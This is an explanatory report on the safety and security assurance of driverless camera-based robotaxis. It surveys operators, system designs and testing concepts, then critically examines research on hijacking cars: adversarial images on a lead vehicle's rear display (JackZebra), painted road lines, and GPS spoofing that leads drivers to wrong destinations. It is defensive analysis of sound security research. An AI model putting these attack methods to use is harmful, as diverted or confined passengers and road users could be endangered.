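# Safety and security assurance of vision-based driverless vehicles

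## What a driverless vision-based vehicle is and how its safety is judged

A driverless vehicle completes trips without a human driving it, either on board or remotely. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. A vehicle is vision-based when its ADS relies mainly or only on camera images. Driverless vision-based cars now carry paying passengers in American cities, and public debate about their safety focuses mostly on how often they crash. Crash counts are a good start, but they are a poor guide to what happens when someone tries to deceive the cameras, and they don't include smooth rides that end at the wrong address.

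SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, the human is the driver, even when the car steers and brakes by itself, because the human has to watch the road throughout. The supervised version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which private owners use, belongs in this group despite its name. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must take over on request. A Level 4 system also handles its own failures, so nobody has to stand by. A Level 5 system does the same without limits on where and when it can drive. Robotaxis with no driver count as Level 4. The levels describe who is responsible for what and don't measure how well the system drives.

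The limits of Level 4 form the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the developer designed the ADS. For example, in September 2026 Tesla's paid service ran from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. in six cities. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) quotes the company's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that round-the-clock service had to wait for a software upgrade.

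### Who runs driverless services

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. In early October 2026 it operated over 4,000 driverless vehicles in 15 US markets and provided more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Teslas Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC story. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* puts the weekly figure for May 2024 at about 50,000. California accounts for much of the current total. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates from state data that Waymo provided roughly 357,000 rides a week there in September.

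Tesla has more vehicles registered for driverless operation in Texas than Waymo, but it has driven far fewer driverless miles overall. Texas listed 1,507 Tesla vehicles and 1,321 Waymo vehicles in mid-November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), though a registered car is not necessarily carrying riders. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) cites Tesla's own count of 3.1 million driverless miles between 22 January and 18 October 2026, while Waymo's cumulative total stood at 270 million. Tesla's fleet includes ordinary Model Y cars and the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. The Cybercab opened to the public in Austin in September and in Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). In the San Francisco Bay Area, a safety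 monitor still rides in Tesla's cars.

Amazon's Zoox also builds a vehicle without driver controls. It serves the public in San Francisco and Las Vegas and has carried over a million riders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026). In July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, gave Zoox an exemption that makes paid rides possible and allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to Inland News Today's *Amazon’s Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026).

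The largest operator in China is Apollo Go. Its owner, Baidu (2026), reports about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter and a "footprint" of 30 cities. Some of those cities may not have a passenger service, since Baidu was still only testing in London and Hong Kong. Apollo Go's competitor Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, according to am730's *小馬智行第三季業績 股東應佔虧損按年跌14%*.

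### One trip, from the booking to the wheels

When a passenger books a ride to a hospital across town, the app turns the address into a point on a digital map, and a route planner, like a satnav, searches the road network for a sequence of streets leading there. More detailed planning follows. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) distinguishes path planning, which finds the way from origin to destination, from behaviour planning, which decides matters such as whether to yield or change lanes, and motion planning, which sets the exact curve and speed.

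The driving software may never receive the whole route. In most research models, it receives a navigation command such as "turn left" instead. *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how different models use this command. Some convert it into a string of numbers and take it as input alongside the car's speed and other information about the car's state. The VAD model computes a path for every possible command and keeps the one that matches the command it received. The paper argues that bare commands leave the intention ambiguous. For example, "turn left" could refer to either of two side streets on the left that are thirty metres apart. The paper proposes supplying turn-by-turn instructions and the navigation path as well.

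The cameras deliver images many times a second. The model uses the images and the command to compute waypoints, a series of timed points that mark where the car should be over the next few seconds. A controller turns the waypoints into steering angles and braking force. In the Cybercab, the control signals to the steering and brakes are electrical. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* describes steering by wire and an electronically controlled actuator on each brake caliper, with no hydraulic fluid. The cycle repeats with new images as the car moves.

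*Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues that models which encode the navigation command as just another input respond too weakly when it changes. The training data are a likely cause. In real-world datasets, the commands are inferred from the path the human driver took, so command and path always agree, and a model can often imitate the driver from the images alone. A car built this way could keep its lane, stop for pedestrians and still take the wrong turning. Good lane-keeping is therefore no evidence of route integrity, which means that a vehicle reaches the intended destination by the intended sequence of navigation decisions.

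### Modular designs, end-to-end models and their sensors

The classical design is modular. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes its layers: sensors collect raw data, a mapping and localisation layer works out where the car is, a perception module detects objects and drivable space, and prediction and planning build on these results. Each layer passes on output that an engineer can inspect, such as a box around a pedestrian. An end-to-end design instead uses one learned model to turn camera images and navigation input into a planned path or controls.

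*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) tested an end-to-end system and a modular system on a real car, on a 450-metre public street without lane markings. The end-to-end model was trained on 292,000 images, each paired with a steering command, and it produced steering commands directly from images. The modular system used lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and a stored map of the lanes, and it adjusted its path around parked cars. The street had three curves and no intersections, so neither system had to choose a turn. The results are therefore evidence about steering but not about route integrity.

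Commercial systems are less clearly modular or end-to-end. Miller's essay *Seeing Like a Sedan* reports that Waymo trains its networks jointly but keeps perception and planning apart, so that engineers can tell a misreading of the scene from a bad decision. Tesla's system turns images directly into driving commands, and Miller writes that if the car brakes, there is no way to be certain why. That is probably too strong a claim about end-to-end models in general. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded and points out that these systems keep internal structure and train it around the final driving behaviour. Still, a tester who wants to know whether a car detected a stop sign has an obvious place to look in a modular system and may not have one in an end-to-end model.

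Driverless vehicles differ in the sensors they use. Waymo and Zoox use lidar and radar as well as cameras. Miller reports that the Cybercab has eight cameras and no lidar or radar, although he also reports that Tesla brought a radar unit back into its hardware in late 2023. Lidar and radar measure distance directly by sending out a signal and timing its return. A camera only receives light, so software has to estimate distance by comparing two viewpoints or successive frames. Tesla defends its reliance on cameras by arguing that people also drive by sight, while its critics object that cameras work poorly in glare, darkness and fog.

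Lidar helps against some visual deceptions but not others. It detects a photograph of a road on the back of a lorry as a flat surface. But neither lidar nor radar can read a traffic light, and all of these cars depend on their cameras to read the wording of a temporary sign.

### What goes with the driver

When mud covers a camera at Level 2, the human takes the wheel. A Level 4 car with no driver lacks that fallback, so it needs degradation detection, a function that detects when the cameras can no longer see well enough. It then has to reach a minimal risk condition, the safe stopped state for an ADS that cannot continue. Miller describes a Waymo in dense San Francisco fog that found a place to pull over and suspended the trip. Whether a stop is safe depends on the place, since a car that would be fine at a quiet kerb could block a fire engine elsewhere. Inland News Today reported that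 in the summer of 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police and other first responders.

Operators fill part of the gap with remote assistance, in which staff at a distance advise the vehicle or talk to its riders without steering it. An assistant might confirm that a lane is closed and suggest a way round while the ADS keeps driving. If the assistant steers, the assistant is the driver and the vehicle is no longer driverless in the sense used here. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter hostile to Tesla, counts five interventions by remote operators in the company's crash reports and takes them as a reason to doubt its claim to Level 4. The interventions undermine that claim only if the remote operators steered the vehicles rather than advised them.

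The driver was also the person who would notice a wrong turn, since a taxi driver knows the destination and roughly which way it lies. The nearest equivalent in a driverless car is to compare its satellite position with the planned route, but navigation software that detects the car is off its route will often just compute a new one. The passenger may be looking at a phone and not notice. Early Cybercab riders' complaints included pickups and drop-offs in the wrong place, according to the CNBC story. Such errors are mostly a nuisance, but crash statistics don't include them.

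### Three sources of danger

A driverless car can become dangerous because a part breaks, because the system handles a scene badly even though every part works, or because someone tries to deceive it. The first two are safety problems, while the third is a security problem and differs from them because it involves an opponent who adapts.

Construction zones are a current example of a scene that driverless cars handle badly. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three Waymo cars drove into one on 5 November 2026. Waymo said that its recent encounters of this kind involved no injuries or collisions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles still banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing repeated incursions; similar ones had happened in May. So a regulator can act on repeated failures before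 anyone gets hurt.

*Beyond Crash* (2026) provides the most relevant example of deception. Its system, JackZebra, shows images on the rear of one car to influence the driverless car behind it. The aim is route hijacking, which breaks route integrity while the targeted car continues to drive normally.

A stop sign shows why these dangers need different evidence. Sun-bleached signs occur at some rate in ordinary traffic, and a fleet passes them every day. If its cars pass *n* such signs and miss none, a standard rule of thumb puts the true miss rate below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. After 300,000 signs, that is one in 100,000. The rule assumes that the passes are independent and that future signs resemble past ones, assumptions that can fail in a new city or with a new software version. Still, more miles give more confidence, and the same is true for broken parts, where engineers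 count failures per hour of use.

Now suppose somebody has put stickers on the sign, designed to stop this particular model from reading it as a stop sign. The 300,000 earlier passes may include no sign like it, so even a spotless record over millions of miles would not rule out this failure. Because the attacker chose stickers that work, the miss rate at this one corner can be close to 1 while the fleet's average hardly changes. The expected number of misses is the number of times cars meet an altered sign, multiplied by the chance that the alteration works. Past driving is a poor guide to how often cars will meet altered signs, because that depends on what people want to do and can jump in the week someone publishes a method. Records of past driving may also contain no measurement of how often the alteration works. Cars in a fleet generally run the same software, so stickers that fool one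 will probably fool the others.

### The vocabulary of testing and approval

The stickers are a simple adversarial patch, an image that an attacker computes to make a vision model give a chosen wrong output and places in the scene. Testers cannot try every possible patch, so they begin with a threat model, a statement of what they assume an attacker knows, has and wants. The attacker in JackZebra has a car in front of the victim, a map of the town, patches prepared for places on that map, and a continuous view of how the victim reacts. A car that withstands stickers on signs may still fail against that attacker, so a finding that a car "resists attack" applies only to the threat model used in the test.

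How testers run the experiment matters as much. The easier method is to show a model recorded images and compare its planned path with the correct one. In a closed-loop test, the system's output moves the vehicle and so changes the images it receives next. A patch that bends the path in a single frame may stop working once the car has shifted half a metre and the viewing angle has changed. Small errors may also add up until the car is in another lane. Testers cannot tell from recorded images which of these will happen, so a claim about where a car ends up needs a closed-loop test.

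Developers present such evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Mileage can provide much of the evidence about broken parts and difficult scenes. To address deception, a safety case must also include a threat model and tests based on that model, however many miles it cites.

Countries differ in who judges a vehicle's safety and when. The United States uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets federal standards and the regulator may check afterwards. NHTSA is now checking the Cybercab, according to Engadget's *Tesla plans to start selling Cybercabs by the end of the year* (2026). The European Union and Britain use type approval, which requires an authority to approve a vehicle type before anyone sells or uses it.

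## An experiment that led driverless cars to the wrong destination

Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) made a simulated car take the wrong turning by putting black lines on the road. In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, they tested how an end-to-end model responded to these lines in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Most of their patterns were meant to cause collisions and lane violations. In one set of experiments, though, they tried to lead the car down a street they had chosen without any mishap. They called this hijacking.

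The model received a camera image, the car's speed and a command to go left, right or straight on at the next intersection. The simulator had only three-way intersections, which gave six pairings of a commanded direction with a different direction that the attacker wanted. For each pairing, the researchers searched for lines that made the car steer as it would have under the other command. They counted a hijack only if the car made the attacker's turn and committed no infraction on the way. They found patterns that worked for five of the six pairings, but none that made a car commanded to go straight turn left.

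The search found patterns that worked in five of the six set-ups, but most patterns failed. The success rate per attempt was highest, at 25.9 percent, for making a right-turning car go straight, and was 1.4 percent for making a right-turning car go left. These rates are only mildly reassuring, because an attacker with a simulator can discard the failures and paint a pattern that works. The researchers also examined which parts of the image affected the steering in one of their crash experiments. The model had apparently responded to the painted lines as if they were a kerb.

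A painted line cannot change in response to what the car does next, and it works at one junction at most. JackZebra, the system in *Beyond Crash*, instead uses a moving vehicle whose rear display changes as the targeted car responds. Some other work uses "hijacking" for attacks with a different aim. In *ControlLoc*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) use it for an attack on a car's perception that causes collisions and needless emergency stops. The term "route integrity" comes from *Beyond Crash*.

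### What the attacker has and knows

Besides the lead vehicle and its display, the attacker has a rear-facing camera, a chosen route and a small set of images, each computed to make the driving model steer in a particular direction. The attacker influences the victim only through the victim's front camera, and so does not need to break into its computers. At a red light or stop sign, the lead vehicle stops and switches off its display, so that the victim's model responds to the light or sign as it normally would.

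The most demanding assumption is that the attacker has a copy of the driving model, or a similar model, with which to compute the images. In the main experiments the attacker has an exact copy. In a smaller experiment the attacker has a related model, as might happen after a software update. Both models attacked were published research models, so copies were easy to get. To misdirect a commercial robotaxi, an attacker would have to steal its model, extract it from a vehicle or build a good imitation.

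SimLingo (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the first of the two models attacked, drives from camera images, without lidar. It also receives the car's speed and either a command such as "turn left" or the satellite coordinates of the next two points on the route. It predicts where the car should be at quarter-second intervals, which sets the speed, and a path with one point per metre, which sets the steering. The second model, TCP, is earlier and much smaller, and also predicts a path.

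JackZebra changes only what the camera captures. The navigation input keeps pointing to the correct street, so a hijack succeeds only when the image outweighs that input. This is plausible because models of this kind respond weakly to navigation commands. The navigation points can also be sparse, up to 200 metres apart in the version of the CARLA driving task that SimLingo was built for.

### How small steering errors add up to a different route

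If an image bends a car's path from a straight line into a gentle curve with radius *R*, the car moves sideways by roughly *s*²/(2*R*) after travelling a distance *s*. With a radius of 100 metres, the car moves half a metre sideways after 10 metres of driving, 2 metres after 20 and 4.5 metres after 30. A traffic lane is about 3.5 metres wide, so a bend that a passenger would hardly feel at low speed can put the car in another lane within 30 metres.

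The model normally corrects a single nudge off course. When the car sits too far to the right in its lane, for example, the model steers left.

JackZebra counters this with feedback. The camera on the lead vehicle shows where the victim is and which way it is pointing. The system compares this with the attacker's route and displays whichever image should reduce the difference. It repeats this process continually, so when the victim's model steers back towards its own route, the display corrects it before it gets far.

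In one simulated run, the victim car was supposed to turn left at an intersection, but the attacker wanted it to go straight. The lead vehicle merged in front and displayed an image meant to keep the victim driving straight. Near the intersection, the victim began to drift left, as its navigation required. The display then switched to an image that steers the victim right. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and the car went straight.

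Intersections are probably easier to attack than ordinary stretches of road, where lane markings guide the model. Boloor and colleagues found driving straight harder to disrupt than turning. In the middle of an intersection, the markings often stop and several exits look acceptable, so a difference of a few degrees can determine which street the car faces. Once the car has entered the wrong street, its own lane-keeping holds it there.

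### Results in simulation

The researchers randomly selected 13 routes from Bench2Drive, a set of driving tests in CARLA, in towns with several intersections. For each one, they created three routes for the attacker, with one, two and three intersections. All three started at the same point, and the attacker's direction differed from the original at every intersection. This gave 39 attacks on each model.

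The researchers defined three measures. The hijacking success rate is the share of trials in which the victim comes within a small distance of the attacker's destination, such as 6 metres, before a time limit. The hijacking compliance rate is the greatest distance the victim travels along the attacker's route, divided by the length of that route, so a car that fails at the last turn still scores highly. The steering compliance rate is the share of image changes after which the victim's steering moved in the intended direction.

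| Intersections on the attacker's route | SimLingo: arrivals | TCP: arrivals | SimLingo: average share of route followed | TCP: average share of route followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 95.4% | 100% |
| 2 | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 | 93.7% | 91.5% |
| 3 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 85.1% | 87.3% |
| All | 34 of 39 | 34 of 39 | 91.4% | 92.9% |

Steering compliance was lower, at 73.3 percent for SimLingo and 78.8 percent for TCP. The baseline is about 50 percent, because the steering would move in the intended direction that often even if the images had no effect. The victim vehicle did not steer as intended after roughly a quarter of the display changes, but it still reached the wrong destination in 87 percent of the trials. This is expected with feedback, since a failed correction is followed by another.

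The attack succeeded less often on longer routes. Across both models, it succeeded in 25 of 26 trials with one intersection, 23 of 26 with two and 20 of 26 with three. *Beyond Crash* attributes this decline to the number of decision points at which the attacker has to keep control. If the attack independently had the same 96 percent chance of success at every intersection as on the shortest routes, it would have succeeded in about 23 of the 26 longest trials. Later intersections may be harder, but the difference of three trials could also be due to chance.

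The routes were short. On the longest ones, SimLingo followed the attacker for an average of 174 metres, which at 85 percent compliance implies a full length of about 200 metres. A passenger who got out there could walk to the right address in a few minutes. To take someone to another part of town, the attacker would have to succeed at many more intersections. The attack succeeded at three in a row 77 percent of the time, which implies a rate of about 92 percent for each intersection. At that rate, it would succeed at twenty in a row about one time in six. This extrapolation is crude because it assumes that the intersections are independent and equally difficult, but it shows that the result of 34 out of 39 is a poor guide to a whole taxi ride.

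The reasons for the failures are unclear. The first version of *Beyond Crash*, from February 2026, attributes them to sharp turns and describes a case in which both cars got stuck at an intersection where the attacker's route turned by 135 degrees. A later version reports the same 34 of 39 for SimLingo but attributes most failures to crashes of the simulator software, traffic lights that separated the two cars, and streets too narrow for the manoeuvre. Simulator crashes have nothing to do with the victim's resistance, so counting them as failures makes the attack look weaker than it was. If sharp turns were the cause, there are places to which this attacker cannot lead a car directly.

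### How much weight 34 of 39 can bear

The 39 trials aren't independent. Three attacks from the same starting point share a town and a first stretch of road, so a feature that helps or hinders one will often affect the others. If the trials were independent, 34 successes would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 73 to 94 percent by Wilson's method, a standard method for proportions.

If the three attacks from each start always succeeded or failed together, the experiment would contain only 13 separate pieces of evidence, and the same success rate would have an interval of about 61 to 97 percent. The true uncertainty lies between this extreme and full independence, since the longer routes failed more often than the shorter ones from the same starts. TCP's identical score does not double the evidence, because the researchers used the same 39 routes for both models.

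Both intervals cover only the uncertainty from sampling a few routes from this benchmark. They don't account for the differences between the simulator and a real street, or between these two models and the software in a commercial car.

That last difference is large for TCP. *VECTOR-Drive* (2026), a paper on a newer driving model, reports that TCP has a success rate of 15 percent across the 220 Bench2Drive routes with no attacker present. The two rates measure different things, since the benchmark tests the car in staged traffic situations, while JackZebra only requires the car to arrive near the chosen place. Still, TCP fails most of the benchmark's routes, which makes it a poor stand-in for a car that carries the public.

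*Beyond Crash* also defines success more loosely than Boloor and colleagues did in 2019. They excluded any hijack in which the car committed an infraction. *Beyond Crash* counts arrivals and reports traffic violations separately, so some of its successes might not have qualified under the 2019 rule.

### Weather, unfamiliar models and smoothed images

The researchers ran the attack on one randomly chosen route under 14 combinations of weather and light. The victim followed the whole route in 11 of them. Two of the three failures came in heavy rain, one at noon and one at sunset, when water blurred the victim's view of the display. The third came at a cloudy sunset, when low sunlight reflected off the back of the lead vehicle and shifted the colours of the image. *Beyond Crash* notes that such conditions are also difficult for ordinary automated driving.

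The attack also worked at three levels of traffic. The traffic density is uncertain because the table gives twice as many vehicles per lane as the text at every level. For the heaviest traffic, the table gives eight vehicles per lane and the text gives four.

The transfer test used images computed for one version of TCP against two other versions, on four routes. The paper's text reports 100 percent compliance, but its table shows this only for the first target model. The second followed only 89 percent of one route and 79 percent of another. All three versions were closely related and shared the same type of image-processing network. The result supports the narrow claim that a software update may not stop the attack, but it is weak evidence that someone could prepare images on a public model and use them against an unrelated commercial one.

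Results for other models are a reason for caution. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on several planners, using recorded driving logs and a single image meant to work across many scenes. One planner's score dropped by at most 3.3 percent. The same planner did badly when the researchers altered its input images digitally, so it was not robust in general, but the patch failed to exploit its weakness. The study's patches were meant to cause unsafe driving and, unlike JackZebra's, did not adapt to the victim, so its results don't contradict the hijacking results. They do show that a patch's effect depends heavily on the model.

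The researchers also tried a defence that filters the camera image before the driving model receives it. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) introduced the original method for programs that classify photographs. Adversarial patches tend to pack many abrupt changes of brightness and colour into a small area, so the method finds the blocks of the image where neighbouring pixels differ most sharply and dampens those differences. In the paper's test, a patch covering about 2 percent of the picture cut a classifier's accuracy from 75.6 to 11.0 percent, and smoothing brought it back to 70.9 percent. Smoothing also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by about four and a half percentage points.

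Smoothing cut JackZebra's success from 13 of 14 trials to 9 of 14. *Beyond Crash* interprets this as a minor loss near the end of long routes. This understates the defence's effect, because failed attacks rose from one to five by the study's own main measure. However, 14 trials are too few to tell a moderate benefit from a large one, and a defence that still lets most attacks through is not enough by itself.

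The filter also seems to have been a weak version of the original, which might have done better. The researchers used a light Gaussian blur, which softens the whole image, while Naseer and colleagues' method targets suspicious blocks. In the 2018 comparison, a Gaussian filter restored accuracy to only 59.5 percent against the same small patch and did more damage to unaltered pictures. In the JackZebra test, the pixel changes inside the patch were still 10.3 times as strong as those around it after filtering.

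The filter might also have made the car drive worse. Renz and colleagues point out that a traffic light across a large intersection may occupy only a few pixels, and a filter that suppresses small, sharp details could make it fainter. Anyone proposing such a defence would have to test the car with the filter on, both in ordinary driving and under attack, including attacks by someone who knows about the filter and designs images to survive it.

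### The trial with a model car

The physical trial was much more modest than the simulations. A small model car driven by TCP, the victim, followed another model car with a screen on its back. The trial used two indoor settings with different floors, lighting and tracks. The victim had a standing instruction to go straight, while the screen showed a fixed sequence of images: left, straight and right in the first setting, then right and straight in the second.

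The images affected the steering. In the first setting, the average angle was 1.4 degrees to the right with no patch on the screen, 20.5 degrees to the left with the left-hand image, and 13.1 degrees to the right with the right-hand image. In the second setting, the right-hand image produced an angle of 10.0 degrees to the right. According to the text, the steering returned close to zero under the "straight" image. This fits the second setting, but the average in the table for the first setting is 5.3 degrees to the left.

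So a real camera and a real screen can reproduce the basic effect, which is useful to know because many attacks fail when they depend on printed or displayed images. But the trial didn't give the victim car a destination. The sequence of images was also fixed in advance, so the trial didn't test whether feedback could steer a car back to the attacker's route after it strayed.

*Beyond Crash* reports a compliance rate of 100 percent for both settings, which here means that the victim completed the sequence. In the simulations, the compliance rate measures progress along a route. The abstract of the later version says that simulated and real-world evaluations show cars leaving their routes and stopping at places the attacker chose. Only the simulations support that claim, because the physical trial shows just that displayed images can steer a model car.

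### What "stealthy" means in the study

A hijack is much less dangerous if a passenger notices it at once. To assess how noticeable an attack would be, the researchers compared how the victim car drove under attack with how the same car drove when its navigation was set to the attacker's route. They reasoned that if the two looked alike, an observer might assume the car was following its intended route.

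On the study's measures, the hijacked car drove at least as smoothly as it did in normal driving. Its path had an average curvature of 2.89, against 3.47 normally, and it reversed its steering about as often. It averaged 44 hard brakes, against 97. According to the paper's text, the range of values under attack contains the normal range, but in its table the normal range contains the range under attack for all three measures. The extremes were therefore milder under attack, which supports the claim of smoothness.

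The braking figures are odd, however, because 97 hard brakes on a route of at most a couple of hundred metres is about one every two metres. Either the count registers every moment of strong deceleration as a new event, or the model brakes very jerkily even without an attack. In the second case, almost any driving would look smooth by comparison. The lead vehicle also reduces braking, as *Beyond Crash* acknowledges, because it tries to keep a constant distance, which gives the victim less reason to brake.

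The victim did worse on traffic rules. It obeyed all seven red lights, but it ran two of five stop signs under attack and none in normal driving. Both times it ran a sign, it had stopped behind the lead vehicle and then failed to stop again at the line. *Beyond Crash* compares this to the rolling stops of human drivers. But a car that enters an intersection without stopping can hit someone, so the attack can endanger people inside and outside the car.

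None of these measures involves a passenger. A rider who knows the area may notice a wrong street, however gently the car turns into it. The map on the rider's phone could also reveal the hijack, as could the bright screen of strange patterns on the lead vehicle directly ahead. Finding out how often riders notice would require experiments with people.

### What the tested cars lacked

The simulated cars had a driving model and a planned route, but they lacked much of what surrounds the model in a commercial service. Waymo's and Zoox's vehicles have sensors that the attacker's display doesn't directly affect. The experiment had no remote assistance, so nobody could ask why the car had left its route. It also had no monitor to compare the car's position with the planned route and stop the trip after a wrong turn, although *Beyond Crash* recommends future defences that cross-check camera, map,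 satellite position and motion.

The hijack worked even though the simulated victim car had a satellite receiver. Knowing the car's position helps only if some part of the system checks it against the route and can overrule the driving model. If the navigation software recomputed the route after each wrong turn, the attacker would have to divert the car again at every intersection, because each new route would lead back towards the passenger's destination. Rerouting could also hide the attack, because the software would register the car as on course once it had computed a new route.

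## Whether people notice a wrong route, and what has happened to robotaxi riders

*Beyond Crash* assumes that passengers may not notice a change of route, especially if they are in an unfamiliar city or aren't watching where the car goes. The closest experimental evidence comes from people who were driving. In *All Your GPS Are Belong To Us* (2018), Zeng, Liu and colleagues gave a navigation app false GPS positions, and 38 of 40 people followed its directions to the wrong destination.

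The researchers attacked the satellite signal and did not alter the view of the road. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, so a transmitter near the car can imitate them (called spoofing) and make a receiver compute a false position.

### How the false directions matched real streets

A driver would soon notice a randomly chosen false position, because the app might say to turn left where there is no left turn. Zeng and colleagues looked for false positions that avoid such mismatches with the road. In their example, a visitor is driving from New Jersey to the Empire State Building. As the car leaves the Lincoln Tunnel, the attacker shifts its apparent position to a nearby street, and the app computes a new route from there.

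The attacker has already searched the map for a route from the car's real position that also fits the new instructions, with turns in the same order and similar distances between them. The attacker then moves the false position along the app's route at roughly the speed of the real car, so each instruction comes just before a real turning. The driver follows every instruction and ends up somewhere else, while the app shows the car approaching the right address.

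The researchers used records of 600 taxi trips in Manhattan and Boston to test how often such streets exist. Their basic search found at least one false route for every trip, and 335 on average. The attacker has less choice about where the victim ends up. For the median Manhattan trip, the false routes could reach about 70 percent of the 500-metre squares within 500 metres of the original route, but only 20 percent of those within two kilometres.

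Zeng and colleagues also tried the attack twice on their own car, at night in a Chinese suburb. The car ended up 2.1 kilometres from its destination on one drive and 2.5 on the other. The driver was one of the researchers and followed the app deliberately, so the drives showed that the false signals work in a moving car but not that they would fool anyone.

### The trial with 40 drivers

To find out whether people would notice a wrong route, the researchers modified a truck-driving game and recruited 20 people in the United States and 20 in China. They told participants that the study was testing how easy the software was to use. Each participant drove through a simulated Budapest to deliver a package, following Google Maps on a real phone. They made the same delivery up to four times: on a rainy night, a clear night, a rainy day and a clear day. The false route included a highway, while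 the route on the phone used only local roads, so the two clearly differed.

Thirty-eight of the 40 participants finished all four drives and went to the wrong place every time. One of the other two noticed on his second drive that he was passing a petrol station on a highway, while the phone showed a local road with no petrol station. He then checked the street signs, and the names didn't match those on the phone. The other noticed the mismatch between highway and local road on his first drive.

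Nobody noticed the wrong route during the daytime drives, although the signs were easier to read. By then, the participants may have come to regard it as the normal one. Almost all of them saw the phone lose its signal for about 30 seconds when the attack began, but they kept driving and trusted the directions again when the signal returned. In interviews afterwards, 95 percent said they had experienced GPS faults in real life. Only about a third of the American participants said they usually relied on written information such as street names.

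With 40 participants, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of people who miss the attack is about 83 to 99 percent by Wilson's method. The artificial setting is a bigger source of uncertainty. People steered with a keyboard and mouse and had nothing to lose, and one said that in the game "you are afraid of nothing". The researchers tested only one route, and its Hungarian street names probably meant little to most participants. Half the participants had a computer science background, and Zeng and colleagues argue that the general public would be easier to fool, which is plausible but wasn't tested. The trial is good evidence that people in an unfamiliar city will follow false directions that fit the road, but it gives only a weak indication of how many would.

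### Why a rider differs from a driver

Robotaxi riders would probably notice a wrong route less often than the drivers in the trial did. A driver has to look at the road and match each instruction to a real turning, whereas a rider has no instructions to follow and may look at a phone for the whole trip.

Some riders sleep during the trip. Austin recorded 99 emergency calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026). Austin officials put the number in San Francisco at 250 for 2025. One Los Angeles rider woke to find firefighters opening the door, nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended. Such calls are rare compared with the 15 million rides Waymo provided in 2025, but the count excludes riders who fell asleep and woke on arrival or when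 a remote assistant spoke to them.

However, a rider who looks at a map may have better information than the drivers in the trial, whose map was wrong because of the GPS attack. JackZebra doesn't alter satellite signals, so the rider's phone would show the car leaving its route. An attacker could try to combine the two methods, since Zeng and colleagues' transmitter also took over a phone inside a car, but neither study tested this.

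Whether riders notice a wrong route probably depends a lot on how well they know the area. On a ten-point scale, the American participants in the GPS study rated their use of navigation at 7.85 in unfamiliar places and 4.55 in familiar ones. But even riders who know the area may be used to odd routes, because robotaxis sometimes avoid roads that a human driver would take. For instance, when Waymo stopped using freeways after the construction-zone incidents of May 2026, a detour through side streets would have been normal.

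Neither *Beyond Crash* nor the GPS study put a rider in a driverless car and then diverted it, so the 95 percent figure is not an estimate of how many riders would miss a diversion. Given that figure, though, it would be unwise to rely on riders noticing one.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that the car itself could check for a wrong route by comparing street signs and landmarks with a digital map, which is how the two attentive participants in their study caught the attack. They add that nobody knew how well such a check would withstand images designed to deceive it. In a vision-based car, the check would also depend on the cameras that an attacker is trying to fool.

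Another approach is to compare the satellite position with motion sensors, which register turns and acceleration. This can expose a false route but may miss one that was carefully chosen. Narain, Ranganathan and Noubir (2018), in *Security of GPS/INS based On-road Location Tracking Systems*, studied a driver who wants to go somewhere forbidden while such a system tracks the vehicle. Their algorithms find false routes with bends and turns so similar to the real ones that the motion sensors raise no alarm.

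### Cars that went the wrong way

Riders can be harmed without a crash. The car may take them to the wrong place or along the wrong roads (diversion), or they may be unable to leave it safely (confinement). They may be stuck within reach of someone hostile (exposure to others). They may also not know what the car is doing, or be unable to influence it (loss of information or control). One incident can involve several of these harms.

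In the best-known diversion, a Waymo taking Mike Johns to Phoenix airport in December 2024 began looping around a parking lot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles man is trapped in circling Waymo on way to airport* (2025). He filmed his call with customer support, and the agent mentioned having "received notification" of a possible "routing issue", according to Fox LA's *Waymo passenger almost misses flight after car drives in circles*. Johns said he couldn't get out and asked whether someone had hacked the car, according to Wiley's *Los Angeles man trapped in circling Waymo on way to airport*. He also wondered whether he should climb into the driver's seat. Johns caught his flight, and Waymo told ABC13 that the delay was five minutes and that it had refunded the fare (*Man's ride to airport takes turn after Waymo gets stuck*, 2025).

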